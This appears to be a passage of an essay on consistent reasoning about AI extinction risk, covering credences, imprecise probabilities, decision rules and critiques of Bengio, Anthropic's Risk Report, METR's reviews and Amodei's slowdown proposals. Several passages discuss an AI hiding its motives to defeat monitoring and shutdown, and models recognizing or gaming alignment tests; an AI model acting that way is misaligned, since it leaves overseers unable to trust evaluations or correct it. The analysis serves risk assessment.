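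Casper and colleagues don't always apply their skepticism evenly. They say that if a registration rule catches some companies by mistake, the harm is "practically negligible" compared with the many large-scale risks from AI. They don't measure this harm, and they compare it with risks whose size is in dispute. They may well be right about a few very large companies, several of which had already promised to do much of what is on the list.

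Encryption is also a difficult case for process regulation. Suppose that in the early 1990s the American government had required every programmer who wrote strong encryption software to register it, document its likely uses and report any crime committed with it. These rules would have produced evidence about a technology that officials feared. They would also have given the government a list of the people whose work it was trying to restrict, and some of those people would probably have stopped writing the software. Casper and colleagues answer a similar worry by saying that new restrictions would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. That answer is fair when officials weigh the information honestly, but the programmers had little reason to expect this from a government that had already opened a criminal investigation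 of one of them.

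## What a consistent position requires

The symmetry test can show that a position is inconsistent, but not what a consistent one requires. People with very different views about AI can meet the five requirements below, including some who are nearly sure of safety and some who are nearly sure of catastrophe. But each view has implications that the people who hold it often don't want to accept.

### Five requirements

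Credences must also add up to 1 when there are more than two outcomes, as long as the list covers every possibility and no two can occur together. Suppose someone divides the future into catastrophe, prosperity and something in between, and gives each a credence of 40%. That person should be willing to pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe, and the same for a ticket on each of the other two outcomes. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1 whatever happens, so the buyer is certain to lose 20 cents. Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, but the example shows that the credences contradict each other. The opposite mistake is more common in conversation. A person who calls catastrophe, prosperity and everything in between unlikely can't be right about all three if "unlikely" means less than 30%, because the credences would add up to less than 90%.

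A standard of evidence has to apply whatever the conclusion, and a true claim should be able to meet it. Skeptics often ask for a detailed, plausible scenario before they will take extinction seriously. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks it reasonable to want a detailed argument. When Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could explain which materials would undergo fission and why. But Nielsen lists three obstacles to doing the same for superintelligence. People today can describe only routes to extinction that don't take superhuman intelligence to find, a convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster, and anyone who thinks of a workable method will hesitate to publish it. If he is right, skeptics would lack a good scenario whether or not the danger was real, so the lack of one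 is weak evidence of safety.

Being unable to give evidence for a claim isn't evidence for it. Nielsen believes people will probably one day discover cheap and easy ways to cause a catastrophe, and he admits that this belief rests partly on intuitions from his scientific training. He suspects many economists are unworried because they have little feeling for how much hidden potential the physical world has. But he also says physicists often have poor intuitions about economics, so an economist's sense that societies adapt should be taken as seriously as his sense that nature is dangerous.

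People should also report their confidence in an estimate separately from the estimate itself, because it affects how much new evidence should change the estimate. Suppose two engineers each put the chance of a pump failing at 10%, one because 10 of 100 pumps failed and the other because 1 of 10 did. If 5 of the next 10 pumps fail, the first engineer should raise the estimate to about 14% and the second to 30%. Nielsen follows this rule when he guesses that superintelligence is one to three decades away and calls the guess weakly held. Low confidence in an estimate is not in itself a reason to lower it.

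Anyone who says that something is unpredictable must apply that limit to their own forecasts about it, or explain why those are exempt. A meteorologist in London can't say months ahead whether it will rain on a particular day in July, but can say that July will be warmer than January. The forecast about July is exempt because it rests on a known cause, the tilt of the Earth, whose effect is much larger than that of the day-to-day changes nobody can foresee. Someone who thinks AI is unpredictable but expects it to bring prosperity or extinction needs a cause like that.

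Finally, a speaker has to hold predictions about a policy's effects to the same standard as predictions about the risk. A town deciding whether to build a flood wall needs to know how likely a flood is and how much water the wall would hold back. An official who rejects every estimate of the flood risk as guesswork can't rely on a guess that the wall would make flooding worse. The wall's supporters also can't treat the risk of a flood as proof that the wall would work.

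### Four positions and what they cost

A person can consistently be confident that AI will be safe if they can explain what will keep it safe. For example, they might argue that training gives AIs mostly human values, that monitoring catches the exceptions, and that companies can shut down whatever monitoring catches. If each of these safeguards fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail only 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance of something that defeats all three at once, such as an AI clever enough to hide its motives, the risk is about 5%. So people who hold this position have to show that the safeguards don't share a weakness, and they can't also claim that AI is unpredictable, because they are predicting that it will be safe.

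People who are confident of catastrophe also need to know enough about training to say that it would almost never produce goals humanity could survive. A precaution that cuts a 95% risk by a fifth still leaves a 76% risk, so they tend to want something drastic, such as a worldwide ban. They then have to explain how governments that they expect to mishandle AI could enforce one. They may fairly answer that a ban is worth trying even if it will probably fail, but then they shouldn't describe it as a solution.

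A middling credence, of perhaps 10% to 40%, is easier to defend because it doesn't require anyone to rule out much. But ignorance alone doesn't justify it, and someone who says 20% should be able to explain what evidence supports that figure rather than 2% or 80%. A middling credence can also justify costly precautions. At 20%, a precaution that removes a fifth of the risk is worth up to 4% of everything a catastrophe would destroy. A person who gives this figure and opposes every costly precaution must think the precautions don't work or have some other objection to them. A single outcome can't show that the estimate was right, because both survival and catastrophe are compatible with 20%.

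The last position is real agnosticism, held as an imprecise credence. Someone whose probability of doom ranges from 0.5% to 50% can't say that things will probably be fine, because the top of the range is too high, or that we are probably doomed. Cowen's "radical agnosticism" could be a position of this kind, but only if he dropped his forecast that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. Unlike people who hold the other positions, agnostics may learn very slowly from evidence, and their credence is often too imprecise to guide their decisions.

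### Why a wide range learns slowly

A person with an imprecise credence is like a committee whose members each have a precise credence. The person believes only what every member accepts. If the members' credences in a catastrophe range from 0.5% to 50%, they all agree that it is more likely than one in a thousand. They disagree about whether it is more likely than one in twenty, so the person has no opinion on that.

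When evidence arrives, each member updates separately. Suppose researchers get a result that is ten times as likely if AI is safe as if it is not. The member at 50% should fall to about 9%, and the member at 0.5% to about 0.05%. The whole range moves down, but the highest member's odds of catastrophe are still 199 times the lowest member's, because the evidence divided both by ten.

The table shows how strong the evidence would have to be to put every member on the same side of 5%. Strength here means how many times as likely the evidence is under one answer as under the other.

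| Starting range | Strength needed to put everyone above 5% | Strength needed to put everyone below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.5% to 50% | 10.5 | 19 |
| 0.001% to 99% | About 5,300 | About 1,900 |
| Every value between 0 and 1 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

In the last row, however strong the evidence is, the range includes some starting probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the evidence hardly changes them, so the range stays as wide as it was. Philosophers call this belief inertia. It is awkward for anyone who considers the widest possible range the most open-minded, because a person with that range could watch AIs behave well or badly for a century without learning anything from it.

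Agnostics can avoid this by excluding extreme values at the start, but they can't determine from the evidence how much to exclude, and the table shows that the choice matters a great deal. They should probably state their range and say what evidence would move all of it to one side of an important threshold. If no realistic evidence would do that, they have decided never to have a view, which is different from being uncertain.

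### A precaution worth taking above 5%

Suppose a precaution costs 1% of what is at stake, meaning everything a catastrophe would destroy, and removes 20% of the risk. If the risk is p, the precaution pays when

0.2 × p > 1%

which means when p is above 5%. The table gives the expected loss, as a percentage of the stake, at three levels of risk.

| Risk without the precaution | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it |
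|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |

Someone should take the precaution if they are sure the risk is above 5%, and refuse it if they are sure the risk is below 5%. An agnostic whose range runs from 0.5% to 50% has values on both sides of that threshold and needs a further rule to decide. The estimate that the precaution would remove 20% of the risk is also a forecast, and the threshold depends on it. If the precaution removed only a twentieth of the risk, the threshold would be 20%, and if it removed two-fifths, the threshold would be 2.5%.

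The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the best expected value, but this requires a single figure for the risk, so the agnostic has to average over the range. If every value from 0.5% to 50% is equally likely, the average is about 25%. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the risk is as likely to be between 0.5% and 5% as between 5% and 50%, the average is about 11%. The precaution is worth taking in both cases. But someone who puts 95% of the weight on the lowest value and 5% on the highest gets an average of 3%, and should reject the precaution. The main objection to this rule is that the answer depends on the weights, and a person whose evidence doesn't support one figure for the risk is unlikely to have evidence for one set of weights.

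Worst-case reasoning doesn't weight the probabilities in the range. It compares the options at whichever probability makes each look worst, here 50%. The expected loss is then 41% with the precaution and 50% without it, so by this rule the precaution should be taken, as it should at any price below 10% of the stake. The result depends entirely on the top of the range, which usually has the least evidence behind it. The rule can also lead to rejecting the precaution. Suppose that slowing down might let a reckless rival build the technology first, adding between 0 and 12 percentage points to the risk. The worst-case expected loss with the precaution is then 53%, so by the same rule it should not be taken. People who imagine the worst about AI but not about slowing it down, or the reverse, are applying the rule selectively.

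Robust satisficing is a rule for people who doubt that they can find the best option. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. If the agnostic considers an expected loss of 10% of the stake good enough, they can meet that standard without the precaution as long as the risk is no more than 10%, and with it as long as the risk is no more than 11.25%, so the precaution is more robust. But if they will tolerate an expected loss of only 3%, the limits are 3% without the precaution and 2.5% with it, so the rule advises against it. Oddly, the person with the stricter standard refuses the precaution, because it uses up a third of the loss they can tolerate.

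In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine this rule as a guide to decisions under deep uncertainty, using methods that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND. They ask whether the rule seems plausible only because people who use it are implicitly relying on probabilities. Suppose that in another choice, one option is good enough when the risk is between 0.5% and 5%, and a second is good enough when it is between 5% and 50%. The second range covers ten times as many percentage points, but each covers a tenfold increase in risk, so we can't say which is wider without deciding how much each part should count, which is very close to giving each part a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough" when they could look for the best option and still take robustness into account.

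The remaining advice is to get more information before deciding, but the value of that information also depends on probabilities that an agnostic doesn't claim to have. Suppose the agnostic thinks that the risk is either 0.5% or 50%, and that the lower figure is ten times as likely. The average risk is then 5%, at which the precaution breaks even, and a study that revealed the true figure would be worth about 0.8% of the stake. If the two figures were equally likely, the study would be worth only about 0.45%, because the agnostic would take the precaution anyway, and the study would help only if it showed that the risk was low and the cost of the precaution could be avoided.

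A more practical objection is that nobody may be able to do the study in time. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether increasingly powerful AIs might try to take control from people. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Somebody also has to decide whether companies keep building more powerful AIs while they wait for the results, so doing the study does not avoid the choice between speed and delay.

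Agnosticism therefore doesn't favor either policy. Suppose the precaution is already in force and someone proposes dropping it, which would save 1% of the stake and raise the risk by a quarter. This is the same choice described in reverse, with the same range and threshold. "We don't know, so we shouldn't slow down" and "we don't know, so we shouldn't go ahead" rest on equal ignorance, and each needs a decision rule or a burden of proof to reach its conclusion. Saying that large changes are coming anyway doesn't help, because the agnostic still has to know which policy would make them less dangerous.

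### Bengio's answers to the skeptics

Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists who developed modern neural networks, has argued for precaution while accepting that nobody knows the probabilities. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends averaging over a distribution of possible values, which might come from a poll of experts. This is the expected-value rule, and its weakness is that the result depends on which experts are polled. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction was 3%, below the 5% threshold, but the two groups' medians for existential catastrophe in the 2023 study average about 10%.

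Bengio suggests repeating the poll after the respondents have read his discussion, in which an unworried person asks the questions and a worried person answers them, so the worried side always has the last word. The second poll would be more convincing if half of the respondents had read a dialogue with the roles reversed.

A year later, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024) answered a longer list of objections, including that superintelligence is impossible or far off, that it would be benevolent, that companies will regulate themselves well enough, and that international treaties are impractical. Most of these objections are forecasts that would make precaution unnecessary, so it is fair to ask for evidence before relying on them. But refuting them would show only that nobody has established that AI is safe, not that a catastrophe is likely. A person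 who had read every refutation could still reasonably think the risk was 2%.

The symmetry test applies well to Bengio's views on companies and treaties. He doesn't trust companies to regulate themselves, but he thinks treaties are worth pursuing, although governments also compete with each other and break promises. He could say that a treaty with inspections changes incentives in a way that a company's promise does not. That is a real difference, but the case for treaties then depends on whether inspectors could detect a secret AI project, and that forecast needs its own evidence.

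Bengio also rejects the complaint that worrying about extinction is a version of Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Critics say that people worried about AI similarly multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The complaint doesn't apply to someone who takes the precaution in the worked example, because that precaution is worth taking only if the risk is above 5%. It is stronger against someone who counts trillions of possible future people in the stake, which then becomes so large that a risk of one in a billion might justify the precaution. Bengio's position passes the test as long as his case for precaution rests on probabilities like the ones in his polls and not on the size of the stake alone.

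### METR's agreement with a report it criticized

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from the company's own models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

As part of its case, Anthropic argues that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere and that the company doesn't know about. It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" in two of the claims and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. Suppose the evidence for each claim, taken alone, would lower a starting probability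 of 50% to 20% for "unlikely" and 35% for "somewhat unlikely". If the four kinds of evidence are independent, together they lower the probability to about 2%. If they all depend on the company's ability to notice misalignment, the probability might be only a little below 20%. The report's limitations include a possible shared weakness, which is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

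METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the company's training or safeguards were good.

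This does well on the symmetry test because METR criticized the evidence for a conclusion it accepted, whereas Alexander's Science Czar stopped asking questions as soon as he saw a result he liked. METR had been similarly critical before. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a staff survey in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the fact that nobody had reported the model automating an important field. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

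There is some tension between calling a risk "low" and doubting that the methods would have detected a higher one. Suppose reviewers would conclude that the risk was low 90% of the time when it was low, and 60% of the time when it was not. A reader who was 80% sure beforehand that the risk was low should be only about 86% sure after the verdict. METR's argument from limited capabilities is better than this, because a model's capabilities are easier to test than its motives. But that argument will stop working as the models improve, and the next verdict of "low" will need better evidence about motives or safeguards.

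The October review was also fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and they say that none of their conclusions changed. Readers would never have seen a vetoed review, but the sharp criticism in this one suggests that Anthropic wasn't using the veto to suppress unfavorable findings.

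### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" and says the danger depends heavily on what developers and societies do. This is a useful correction to the way people quote P(doom) as a single number. Suppose someone thinks companies are equally likely to be careful or not, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if they are and 30% if they aren't. That person's P(doom) is 16%, but the 2% and the 30% matter more for choosing a policy.

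Amodei then says that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei names some mechanisms, such as careful training, looking inside a model to see what it is doing, and holding it back when something looks wrong. But he gives no number, and if Cotra is right that nobody has a settled way to measure the danger, it is hard to see how Amodei knows these methods would make it very small. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what would convince it.

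The benefits of AI are held to an easier standard than the risks. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and bring about a renaissance of democracy. He says only that this could happen, but by November he was using the "great benefits" of AI as a reason not to pause. If the risks depend on people's choices, then so do the benefits, and a renaissance of democracy surely depends on what governments do with AI.

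Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow down. Among other measures, he proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and that a government agency be able to make the wait much longer. This combination needs some explanation, because a government that could enforce a 90-day wait on every leading company could perhaps enforce a two-year one. He can consistently answer that a short wait would preserve America's lead over China and a long one would lose it, but his position then depends on how long that lead is.

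Anthropic has taken some steps by itself. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and will try a 14-day waiting period. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a measure of how far the delay set Anthropic back against its competitors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what such measures would achieve. His figures are medians, and he says those for the 60–90 day wait are highly uncertain.

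| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimated that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continued in the meantime, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this.

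These estimates are the kind of evidence that the fifth requirement calls for, but they measure time, not risk. A delay of two months reduces the danger only if people use it to make AI safer, and nobody has a good estimate of how much safer two months would make it. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. He wants companies to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume as slowly as they safely can if China insists on racing. Unlike Amodei's confidence in the right choices, Lifland's plan allows for the possibility that his forecast about China is wrong. But "many years" is also a forecast about a technology that nobody has built, and Lifland should support it with the same kind of evidence he asks of Amodei.
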